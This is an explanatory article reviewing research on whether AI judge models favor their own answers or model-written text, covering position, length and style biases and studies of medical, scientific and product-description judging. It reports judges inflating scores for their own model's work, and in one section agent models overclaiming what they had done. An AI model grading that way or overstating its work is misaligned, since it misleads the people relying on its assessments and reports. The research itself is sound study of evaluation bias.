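# Do AI Evaluators Favor People and Work That Resemble Them?

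## How AI evaluators work

An AI evaluator, or AI judge, is a language model asked to score, rank or choose between people or pieces of work. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Its developers train it further to follow instructions, so that its predicted words usually answer a user's question. People now use AI judges to grade essays, screen job applicants, help draft arbitration awards and, on a very large scale, test and train other language models. Much of the research on these judges is about whether they reward resemblance to themselves over substance.

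### From a prompt to a verdict

A user can turn a language model into a judge with little more than a prompt, the text given to the model. The model produces its judgment by continuing this text. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes a judge's prompt as typically containing the original question, one or more candidate responses, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer to check the responses against. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote such prompts for judging chatbots. They told the model to be impartial, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and end with its verdict in a fixed format that a program could extract.

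The user can ask the judge to score a single item, say from 1 to 10, or to rank a whole list from best to worst. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items and names the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted a trade-off between scoring and pairwise comparison. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so eight essays make 28 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring takes only one judgment per item, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may drift when the user switches to another judge model.

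Many prompts add a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare eight models on 620 questions from practicing US physicians. For each question, the judge saw all eight answers in random order, without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked the eight. The ranking did not have to follow the scores, so the judge could still rank the answers by overall preference.

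An AI judge's scores depend on how the user lays out the rubric. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges tend to favor score options in certain positions, with some models favoring the first in the list and others the last. They also found that changing the order of the criteria shifts the scores.

An AI judge can also misgrade answers to a question it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, ten math questions with candidate answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer in the prompt had misled it. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the prompt as a reference.

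### Why judges replaced human raters

Human raters are slow and expensive. It would be hard to find enough doctors for a study like that of Ansari and colleagues, which had 13,760 judgments, most of them covering eight medical answers or consultations at once. By contrast, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that a thousand pairwise judgments cost between $0.31 and $7.28 across five language models from 2026. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) write in *Reliability without Validity* that the dominant way to evaluate language models is to have a language model judge them.

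Developers also use judges in training. A model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. A bias in the judge can therefore pass into the model being trained. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for example, builds its training reward from rubrics and pairwise comparisons. Judges also have uses outside AI labs. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses of single-item scoring.

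Early support for using AI models as judges came from their agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with one another, though neither rate was very high on these open-ended questions. Agreement has not changed much with later models. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on the same benchmark and scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best judge scored 0.51, compared with 0.88 for the best judge on a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong.

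Average agreement with human raters is a weak test for favoritism, because a judge could match them on nearly every comparison and still favor its own model's work in the few that include it. Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if the judges make different errors. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that models with overlapping training data and similar styles may agree for the same wrong reason.

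### Substance and style

Consider an invented job applicant whose work history reads: "I ran the night desk at a 60-room hotel for four years. I trained six new people. Billing complaints went from ten a month to three." A second version reads: "Results-driven hospitality professional with four years' experience leading overnight front-desk operations at a 60-room property. Trained six new team members and reduced monthly billing complaints by 70%, from ten to three." The job, the years, the trainees and the complaints are the same in both, and these are the substance. The rest is style, and an employer hiring for a night desk has little reason to score the two versions differently. (The line is not always this clean. If the job involves writing to guests, the wording is itself evidence.)

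AI judges respond to style even when the content is the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the light markup that chatbots use for headings and bullet points. Each model's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference. Two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.68 and 0.76, Llama 3.3 scored 0.40, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Readability may not fully explain the preference, since two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time, a wide gap even though the human sample is small. Because chatbots tend to write in markdown, this preference could favor their work even if the judge didn't know who wrote it.

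### Order and length

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick an item because of its place in the list rather than its content. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing two similar answers, and asked three AI judges to compare the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Claude in 24%. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

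The standard remedy for order bias is now to run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdict flips, the pair counts as a tie. In a large study, the user can instead assign the order at random. This leaves the bias in individual verdicts but lets it average out across the study.

A judge whose verdict flips when two answers swap places may have a position bias or may just be inconsistent. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell the two apart when flips are frequent. Suppose an inconsistent judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, independently. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Now suppose a judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*. Its verdicts then disagree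 with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which approaches 1 as *q* approaches 1. Across four older families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), 55.4% of verdicts flipped. For Google's Gemma 2, the figure was 78.8%. Inconsistency of this kind cannot produce that rate, but it fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

Most current judges are much less affected by the order of the items than earlier ones were. Lukassen and colleagues found that, for the 2026 language models they tested, swapping the order changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For two 2024 judges, the figures were 37 and 21. But the bias persists in some cases, and it seems to depend on the task as well as the model. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 percentage points from an even split between the first and second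 items. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when the same model compared text summaries, it picked whichever came second in 794 of the 908 comparisons where its verdict changed with the order.

Awuni and colleagues point out that when swapping the answers flips the verdict, the pair becomes a tie, which erases any real preference the judge had along with the position effect. Studies that rely on swapping can therefore understate favoritism. Swapping also doesn't correct for anything that stays with the text in both positions, such as its style, author or length.

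Length bias is a judge's tendency to rate longer answers higher. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the longer answer in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

More recent results vary, partly because researchers measure different things. Norman and colleagues compared ordinary answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of 21 judges. Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length in such a way that the correct verdict was a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had shown almost no length bias in the Norman study, clearly favored the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter. All five 2026 models tested by Lukassen and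 colleagues penalized padding. The common belief that AI judges prefer long answers fits the models of 2023 better than current ones.

### Four kinds of resemblance

An answer can resemble the evaluator because the same model wrote it. A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own model's output higher than the output's quality warrants. Ansari and colleagues, for instance, found that judges ranked their own model's answers 1.22 positions higher than other judges did. A judge shows family preference when it favors the work of a related model, one from the same developer or lineage. Awuni and colleagues tested for family preference with judges that never saw their own output.

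An AI judge also resembles, more loosely, text written by any language model. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same product or paper, one written by a person and one by a model. The models tended to choose the model-written description, even when a different model had written it. If the two descriptions were equal in substance, this is a preference for model-written text.

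Finally, a person can resemble the evaluator without using a model. An applicant may happen to write in the polished register of the second hotel résumé, or a witness may speak in a way that the evaluator treats as a sign of honesty. Most of the evidence concerns model-written text, which researchers can produce in bulk and attribute with certainty. Much less of it concerns people, and findings about model-written text may not apply to them.

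Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, observes that if each model favors its own prose, a text that suits one judge is at a disadvantage with the others, but if the models share a preference, one model-friendly text works for all of them. A job applicant would have to guess which model the employer uses in the first case, but could use any chatbot in the second.

The idea that AI judges favor their own answers dates from the start of the field. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues named it "self-enhancement bias," a term from social psychology. They used human votes as the reference label, an independent verdict on which item is better. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than the human voters did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded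 that their data could not settle whether the bias existed. They noted that a controlled test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Researchers hold three views on why AI evaluators appear to favor work like their own. One is that evaluators favor their own model's work, perhaps because they can recognize it. Another is that models prefer model-written text, whichever model wrote it, perhaps because it has low perplexity, meaning that a model could easily have predicted it. The skeptical view is that most apparent favoritism is merit or noise. On this view, strong models write good answers and are right to rate them highly, and unstable verdicts account for much of the rest. Suppose a GPT judge ranks a GPT answer above a person's. The three views differ on whether a Claude judge would choose the same answer, whether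 an answer key or a group of experts would, and whether the GPT judge would still choose it if the answers were swapped in order and rewritten in the same style.

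## The view that AI evaluators favor their own work

If AI judges favor their own model's work, two judges comparing the same pair of answers should disagree, each tending to prefer the one its own model wrote. Several research groups have found this pattern, in some cases with large effects. The cause is less clear. The best-known early study proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it, but the newer results can be explained just as well without any such recognition.

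### Recognizing a summary

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. Half the articles came from the XSUM collection and half from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each model then saw an article with two unlabeled summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and picked the one it preferred. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked it which one it had written. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence in its own summary, so a score of 0.5 means no tendency either way.

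GPT-4 was the only one of the three models that could pick out its own work and the only one that clearly preferred it. It scored 0.67 on recognition and 0.71 on preference for the XSUM articles, and 0.75 and 0.91 for the CNN set. The other two models scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on recognition, which is close to guessing, and between 0.43 and 0.58 on preference.

GPT-4 may have favored its own summaries because they were the best. To check, the researchers collected 900 judgments from 20 human annotators, who chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries less strongly than GPT-4 did. The comparison is loose because GPT-4's preference scores also cover how it rated its summaries against human ones, which the annotators did not rate.

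The researchers then used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, to teach GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries. They trained it on 500 articles from the CNN set. On the remaining articles, its recognition score rose from 0.48 to 0.96. Its preference score rose from 0.43 to 0.97, although nothing in the training concerned quality. Both scores also rose on the XSUM articles, which were not used in that training. Across the fine-tuned models, preference rose almost linearly with recognition. Better writing does not explain the increase in preference, because judges slightly preferred the summaries the models had written before fine-tuning.

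The control runs leave open whether recognition causes preference. The researchers also trained models on unrelated questions, such as which summary is longer, and these models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference scores. GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN summary scored 0.17 on recognition and 0.19 on preference, probably because it kept picking the longer summary whichever question it saw. The recognition and preference prompts are much alike, and both ask for only a "1" or "2". A model trained to pick its own summary might likewise keep picking it when asked which summary it prefers. The Llama 2 results also support a causal link less well, since the same training moved its scores much less and not always upward. Panickssery and colleagues described their results as initial evidence, and they defined the terms so that a model can prefer its own text without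 recognizing it.

### Taking quality out of the comparison

One sign of favoritism can be detected without an independent judgment of which summary is better. Panickssery and colleagues point out that when two models each prefer their own summaries to the other's, and their preference scores add up to more than 1, there must be some pairs where both models prefer their own summary. They can't both be right about those pairs, but the scores don't show which model is wrong or by how much.

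Measuring the size of the bias requires an independent estimate of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained annotators rate each one, and had the nine models rate them too. They then modeled each judge's score as the sum of three main parts: a baseline for how lenient the judge is, a multiple of the human score, and a self-preference bonus that applies only when the judge wrote the answer. In their illustration, the multiple is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.25, so an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.4 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

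The self-preference bonus was positive for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and close to zero for two older Claude models. It was negative for the small Llama 3 8B, which underrated its own answers.

### Eight models and 620 medical questions

The comparison of medical answers by Ansari and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, gives the view its strongest support so far. They took their questions from a set covering 30 specialties, which Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew from physicians' queries to OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinicians, in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer of the Qwen models answered the questions, and all eight also served as judges. The researchers prompted them not to guess who had written the unlabeled answers.

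They had no human ratings to compare with, so they kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the other judges give an answer minus the rank that its own model's judge gives it:

Answer Rank Bias = (sum of the other judges' ranks) / (*J* − 1) − (own judge's rank)

Here *J* is the number of judges, which is eight, and rank 1 is the best. If the seven other judges rank an answer 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, 4 and 5, for an average of 5, and its own judge ranks it 2, the bias is +3. If the others rank a weak answer 7 on average and its own judge ranks it 6, the bias is +1, even though its own judge also ranked it near the bottom. Writing better answers doesn't in itself raise a model's score on this measure, because every judge ranks the same text. The largest possible value is +7, for an answer that its own judge ranks first and all the others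 rank last.

The average bias was 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges had a positive bias, from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Correcting for the order of the answers did not change the average. The bias varied far less between subjects, from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, than between judges.

A small part of the 1.22 comes from how ranking works. When a judge moves its own answer up, it moves others down, so each answer ranks slightly lower with the seven outside judges, which widens the gap. If every judge did nothing except promote its own answer, an average promotion of about 1.07 places would produce a measured bias of 1.22.

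The researchers also reported Answer Score Bias, which makes the same comparison with the rubric scores, and the own-answer win rate, which is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own.

| Model | Mean rank of its answers, all judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
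| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

### Why the measures disagree

Each measure ranks a different judge as the most biased. By win rate it would be Claude Opus 5, which ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals. But the other judges also tended to rank Opus first, so most of those wins look deserved. Win rate alone would also hide the bias of the two Qwen judges, whose answers were so weak that they lost most comparisons even though each judge somewhat favored its own.

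Answer Score Bias corrects for the quality of the answer but not for how strict the judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges gave them, but this may reflect strictness rather than a bias against its own work, because it also ranked those answers above 93.7% of their rivals. For example, a strict judge might give its own answer 3.5 and every rival 3, while the other judges give all of them 4.25. It would then rank its own answer first despite scoring it 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. Positive scores are ambiguous for the same reason, since a judge that is lenient with every answer will also be lenient with its own.

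Ranks avoid the problem of strictness, because every judge assigns the same eight places. But they limit how much bias a highly ranked model can show. The other judges ranked Opus at about 2.0 on average, so the Opus judge could not have shown a bias much above +1 even if it had ranked its own answer first every time. It did so almost every time, and its bias of +0.97 is close to the maximum. The table therefore does not show that Opus is a fairer judge than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

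GPT-5.6 Sol had more room to raise its own ranking. Its win rate implies that it placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges placed them at about 4.7. A medical benchmark with Sol as its only judge would make an average performer look like one of the best. Ansari and colleagues note that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in published medical benchmarks, and the two OpenAI models in their study had the largest biases.

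### Consultations, rubrics and names

The researchers repeated the test with conversations. In 200 scenarios based on published teaching cases, each of the eight models played the physician and a ninth model, from the French company Mistral, played the patient. The judges ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias at those lengths was +0.57, +0.53, +0.62 and +0.61, about half as large as for the written answers and with no clear trend. The estimated bias was positive for all 32 combinations of judge and length, though three estimates were too small to rule out chance.

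Qwen 3.5 122B offers a useful test of whether quality drives the bias, because its consultations ranked best after two turns and worst after eight. Its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, so its judgments reflected the decline. But at every length, it still ranked its own consultations 0.38 to 0.62 positions higher than the other judges did.

A rubric might create some of the bias if its criteria reward a style that a model both writes in and favors when judging. To test this, Ansari and colleagues dropped the five criteria for 100 of the questions and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The average bias was +1.26, almost the same as before. Qwen 3.8 27B was the only model that no longer showed a clear effect.

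The rubric therefore neither caused nor prevented the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a similar result on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. One small model from Google's Gemma family overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Llama judges were another exception to the general pattern, showing no strong preference for their own answers. The bias was relatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

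Ansari and colleagues labeled every answer with its author for 200 questions and compared the rankings with unlabeled ones for the same questions. With the names shown, the judges' bias toward their own model fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15 positions, and only Opus showed a clear drop individually. Hiding the names, the obvious safeguard, therefore does almost nothing here. If judges favored their own model out of something like loyalty, showing the names should have made the bias worse.

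Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found a stronger effect of labels by swapping them. On the XSUM articles, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with true labels and 0.32 with false ones, so it tended to favor whichever summary carried its name. On the CNN articles, the false labels only lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.89, and they had no effect on Llama 2 with either set. False labels can evidently change some judges' preferences on some tasks. But the 2026 judges showed a large bias without any labels, so that bias must have come from the text.

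Among the written answers, doubling the length went with a rank 1.31 places better. This is compatible with the finding of Lukassen and colleagues that current judges penalize padding, because a longer medical answer may contain more medical information. The benefit of length does not explain the self-preference if all judges favor long answers equally, since a long answer then gains the same amount from each judge and the gain cancels out. Length could still contribute if a judge favored it more than the others did and its own model wrote long answers. The evidence for this is mixed, since models showed less self-preference on their longer written answers and more on their longer consultations.

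### A judge that changed the winner

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference on 178 requests that scientists had sent to K-Dense Web, an AI research tool. Nine models carried out each request. Many requests came with data files, and the models could run code and search the web. Three judges then opened the files each model had produced and scored the work from 0 to 10. The researchers, who work for the company behind the tool, had removed the models' names. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models being scored.

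To correct for both quality and strictness, the researchers compared the gap between a judge's scores for its own work and for everyone else's with the same gap in the other judges' scores. Sol gave its own work an average of 7.90 and everyone else's 5.06, a gap of 2.84. The other two judges also scored Sol's work higher, but by only 2.01, with averages of 8.10 and 6.09. The difference between the gaps, 0.83 points, is Sol's self-preference. The same calculation gives 0.11 for Grok. Grok ranked its own work fifth of nine, and the Qwen judge also ranked Grok's work fifth.

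Sol's bias was about twice the gap between first and second place in the final table. Sol came first with 8.04 and Claude Opus 5 second with 7.61, but both other judges had Opus ahead. Sol scored Opus at 6.40, against 8.15 and 8.29 from the others, which was enough to put Opus second. Sol also ranked another OpenAI model second, while the other judges ranked it fourth, so its bias may extend to related models.

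Two research groups, one studying medical answers and the other scientific data analysis, both found a strong self-preference in GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one task. Grok showed almost no self-preference when it scored its own work alongside its competitors'. How much a judge favors itself seems to depend mostly on which model it is, and an average over several judges can hide these differences.

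### Favoritism or shared standards

These results don't show that Sol was wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their blinded physician review, so Answer Rank Bias measures how far a judge departs from seven other AI models, which could be mistaken themselves. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers once per condition. Brueckner and colleagues had no human scores either. Ordinary errors of judgment, which the skeptical view stresses, could explain some of the apparent favoritism.

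Human labels exist for more general tasks. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They looked at 12 cases in which a judge compared answers that included one from its own model or family. In nine, the judge favored that answer more than both the human annotators and unrelated judges did. This preference was strongest for overall quality and for how natural the text sounded. The result makes it unlikely, at least for everyday questions, that judges favor their own answers only because people prefer those answers too. It does not settle the medical case, where an annotator without medical training could easily miss the better answer.

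Human labels would not remove another difficulty, which is that a model may write and grade by the same learned standard. Suppose one model learned in training that a good medical answer opens with the guideline and cites its source, while another learned that it opens with a direct recommendation. Each will rank its own answers higher than the other does, even if neither recognizes its own work. This may partly explain the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in *K-Bench*. The judges marked 33% of their assessments of Opus's work for overclaiming, or overstating what it had done, compared with 6% of their assessments of Sol's. (Sol was one of these judges, so the figures partly reflect its own opinion.) If Sol is careful about overclaiming in its own work and severe about it in others', it would mark down work like Opus's no matter which model had produced it.

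Ansari and colleagues lean toward this reading. They describe the effect as a model's affinity for its own kind of output, perhaps through a shared style or a preference for certain kinds of evidence, rather than recognition of its own work. Their comparison of model families is consistent with this. Judges favored their family's two answers by 1.27 positions, about as much as they favored their own. But that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not establish whether judges also favor the sibling model's answer.

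Why a judge model favors its own work matters little to someone choosing between AI models on the basis of a benchmark, because a single judge can skew the rankings in either case. It matters more to anyone else whose work a model grades. A judge that relies on recognizing its own text would raise scores only for that text, while a judge that applies its own standards would give the same increase to any text that meets them, including text by another model or a person.

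## The view that they share a taste for model-written text

On this view, AI judges favor text that reads like a language model's, no matter who wrote it. A judge favors its own answers only because they read that way. If so, the same text should keep winning when researchers use a different judge.

### Products, papers and films

The main evidence comes from *AI-AI Bias*, which Laurito and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They borrowed the design from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under names that suggest different ethnic groups. In their study, writing style took the place of the name and was the judge's only clue to who had written a text.

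The researchers collected 109 product listings from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 Wikipedia plot summaries of films, all written by people. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own versions. For the products, they worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human listing. For the abstracts, they read the rest of the paper and were given a target length, because otherwise their abstracts were two or three times as long as the human ones. For the films, they were given only the title and year, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the film in training.

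Each of the same five models then saw a human-written and a model-written description of one item, in both orders, and had to choose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The prompts were about the item, not the writing. Since both descriptions were of the same item, a model that ignored the writing would have had no reason to prefer either one.

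Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made similar choices without knowing who had written what. They compared the human texts only with those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| Writer and item | People choosing the model's version | Models choosing it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | 12 |
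| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues count only the gap as bias. The models' figures may be too low, because position bias pulls them toward an even split. If a model picks whichever item comes first 80% of the time, and otherwise picks the model-written text nine times out of ten, it will choose the model-written text in only 58% of comparisons.

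The human figures are less reliable because they come from a small number of assistants who were not real shoppers or reviewers. The 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias* also counted human votes of "no preference" as votes not cast for the model's text, but dropped the models' unclear answers. Leaving out the undecided votes raises the human preference for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%, which narrows the gap between humans and models somewhat for papers. It raises the figure for GPT-4's product descriptions only from 28% to 30%.

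### Bias or good writing

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the same journal, Yu (2025) questioned the word "bias" because the models might be reacting to regularities of style rather than to who wrote the text. Human texts, particularly those by amateurs, might be less polished even when they contain the same information. And if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for model-written text might just be a preference for effective communication.

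Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that two of the three sets of human texts, the product descriptions and the abstracts, were typically written by experts. Academics work hard on their abstracts, and online sellers often hire professionals, though this is a general observation about online shops and the team did not check who wrote these 109 listings. They had included human choosers to find out whether the model-written texts were better for people too. If a text is more effective only with AI readers, they argued, that is the risk they set out to study.

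They accepted that style may well be the trigger, and they explained it as a halo effect, in which the judge treats the style of a description as evidence about the thing described. So the two sides largely agree on the likely cause but disagree about whether to call the result a bias. *AI-AI Bias* also raises a possibility not discussed in either letter. Human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and model prose mostly lacks them, so some of the preference could be a familiar social prejudice.

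### Do the models prefer their own versions?

With five writers and the same five models choosing, there are 25 combinations for each type of item, and in five of them a model is choosing between its own text and a person's. Żatuchin used this to look for self-preference. He rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices in the researchers' public records and treated the share of choices that went to the model's version as a sum:

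share = baseline + writer effect + chooser effect + own-model premium + error

The writer effect is how appealing a model's descriptions are to every chooser. The chooser effect is how much a model favors model-written text in general. The own-model premium applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model. In a complete grid like this one, the premium equals the average of the five own-model combinations minus the average of the other twenty.

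| Items | Own version chosen | Other models' versions chosen | Own-model premium | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium is 1.9 percentage points. To see how easily chance could produce it, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counts as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these arrangements gave a premium at least as large, hence the *p* of 0.14. Each of the five models wrote three sets of descriptions, and the writer chose its own set more often than any other model did in only 4 of the 15 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

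All five models shared a preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. Even the smallest gap is over twenty times the pooled premium.

The 75 shares, 25 for each type of item, vary about four times as much as they would if the 21,828 choices were independent, so the number of choices exaggerates the evidence. A simpler analysis that treated the choices as independent would have reached the opposite conclusion, that the pooled premium is highly significant. The film results, where the premium came closest to significance, were also the least stable. In three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.

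Position bias could also hide a model's preference for its own work. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, the order in which the descriptions appeared decided 72% of the comparisons, compared with 26% when it judged other models' descriptions. Its raw figures therefore make it look biased against its own work by 19.5 points. It favored its own work by 1.9 points when only comparisons with the same verdict in both orders were counted.

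The reanalysis can't rule out a small self-preference, because it had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and only two come from the same developer. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. That business has a stake in whether one style suits every model, but anyone can recompute his figures from the public data.

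### Why newer judges might still favor themselves

The premium is close to zero here, although Ansari and colleagues found a large self-preference in 2026 judges. The models may have changed, but the designs also differ. Laurito and colleagues always set a model's text against a person's, never against another model's. A judge could prefer its own text to another model's and still choose both over the human version nearly every time. Żatuchin's premium would reflect that preference only if it changed how often each text beat the human one, and on products those rates were already too high to leave much room for a difference. He repeated the calculation on a scale that stretches out differences near 100% and still found no clear premium (*p* = 0.27).

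Medical answers can also disagree about substance, while two product descriptions written from the same list of features mostly can't. Żatuchin ran his test on one other set of results, from Tan and colleagues (2024), who gave models a question with two passages, one retrieved by a search and one written by a model. The own-model premium there was 0.148. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer it would already give, so the model may have chosen the passage because the answers matched. Self-preference may therefore be larger where texts differ in what they claim, and a taste for model-written prose may be the stronger effect where they differ mainly in wording. Nobody has yet tested this directly with the same models on both kinds of task.

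### Why familiar text might score higher

Models from different developers might share a taste because they find the same text easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity. A language model processes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that did come next:

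perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given all the tokens before it. If the model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Since models write by picking tokens to which they assign high probability, their own text tends to have low perplexity for them.

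Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigns high probability. They used 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared answers from two models. For each of six open models, they computed the perplexity of both answers and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters had picked a given answer. Four of the six models favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did.

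They then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four models, an answer with a given advantage in perplexity won about as often whether the judge or another model had written it. Each judge's own answers also had lower perplexity for it, on average, than other models' answers did. If this is right, a judge favors its own answers because they are predictable to it, and it would favor an equally predictable answer by anyone else just as much.

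The clearest case of self-preference in the same study is still unexplained. When the human voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Wataoka and colleagues could not check whether predictability was the reason because they could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities. They found that several Llama models were more sensitive to perplexity than people were, but the dataset had no human votes on those models' own answers.

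The correlation could also have a more innocent explanation, because garbled or mistaken answers are hard to predict too, and a judge should mark them down. The comparison with human voters helps but doesn't fully rule this out, since people can miss mistakes that a model catches. A better test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

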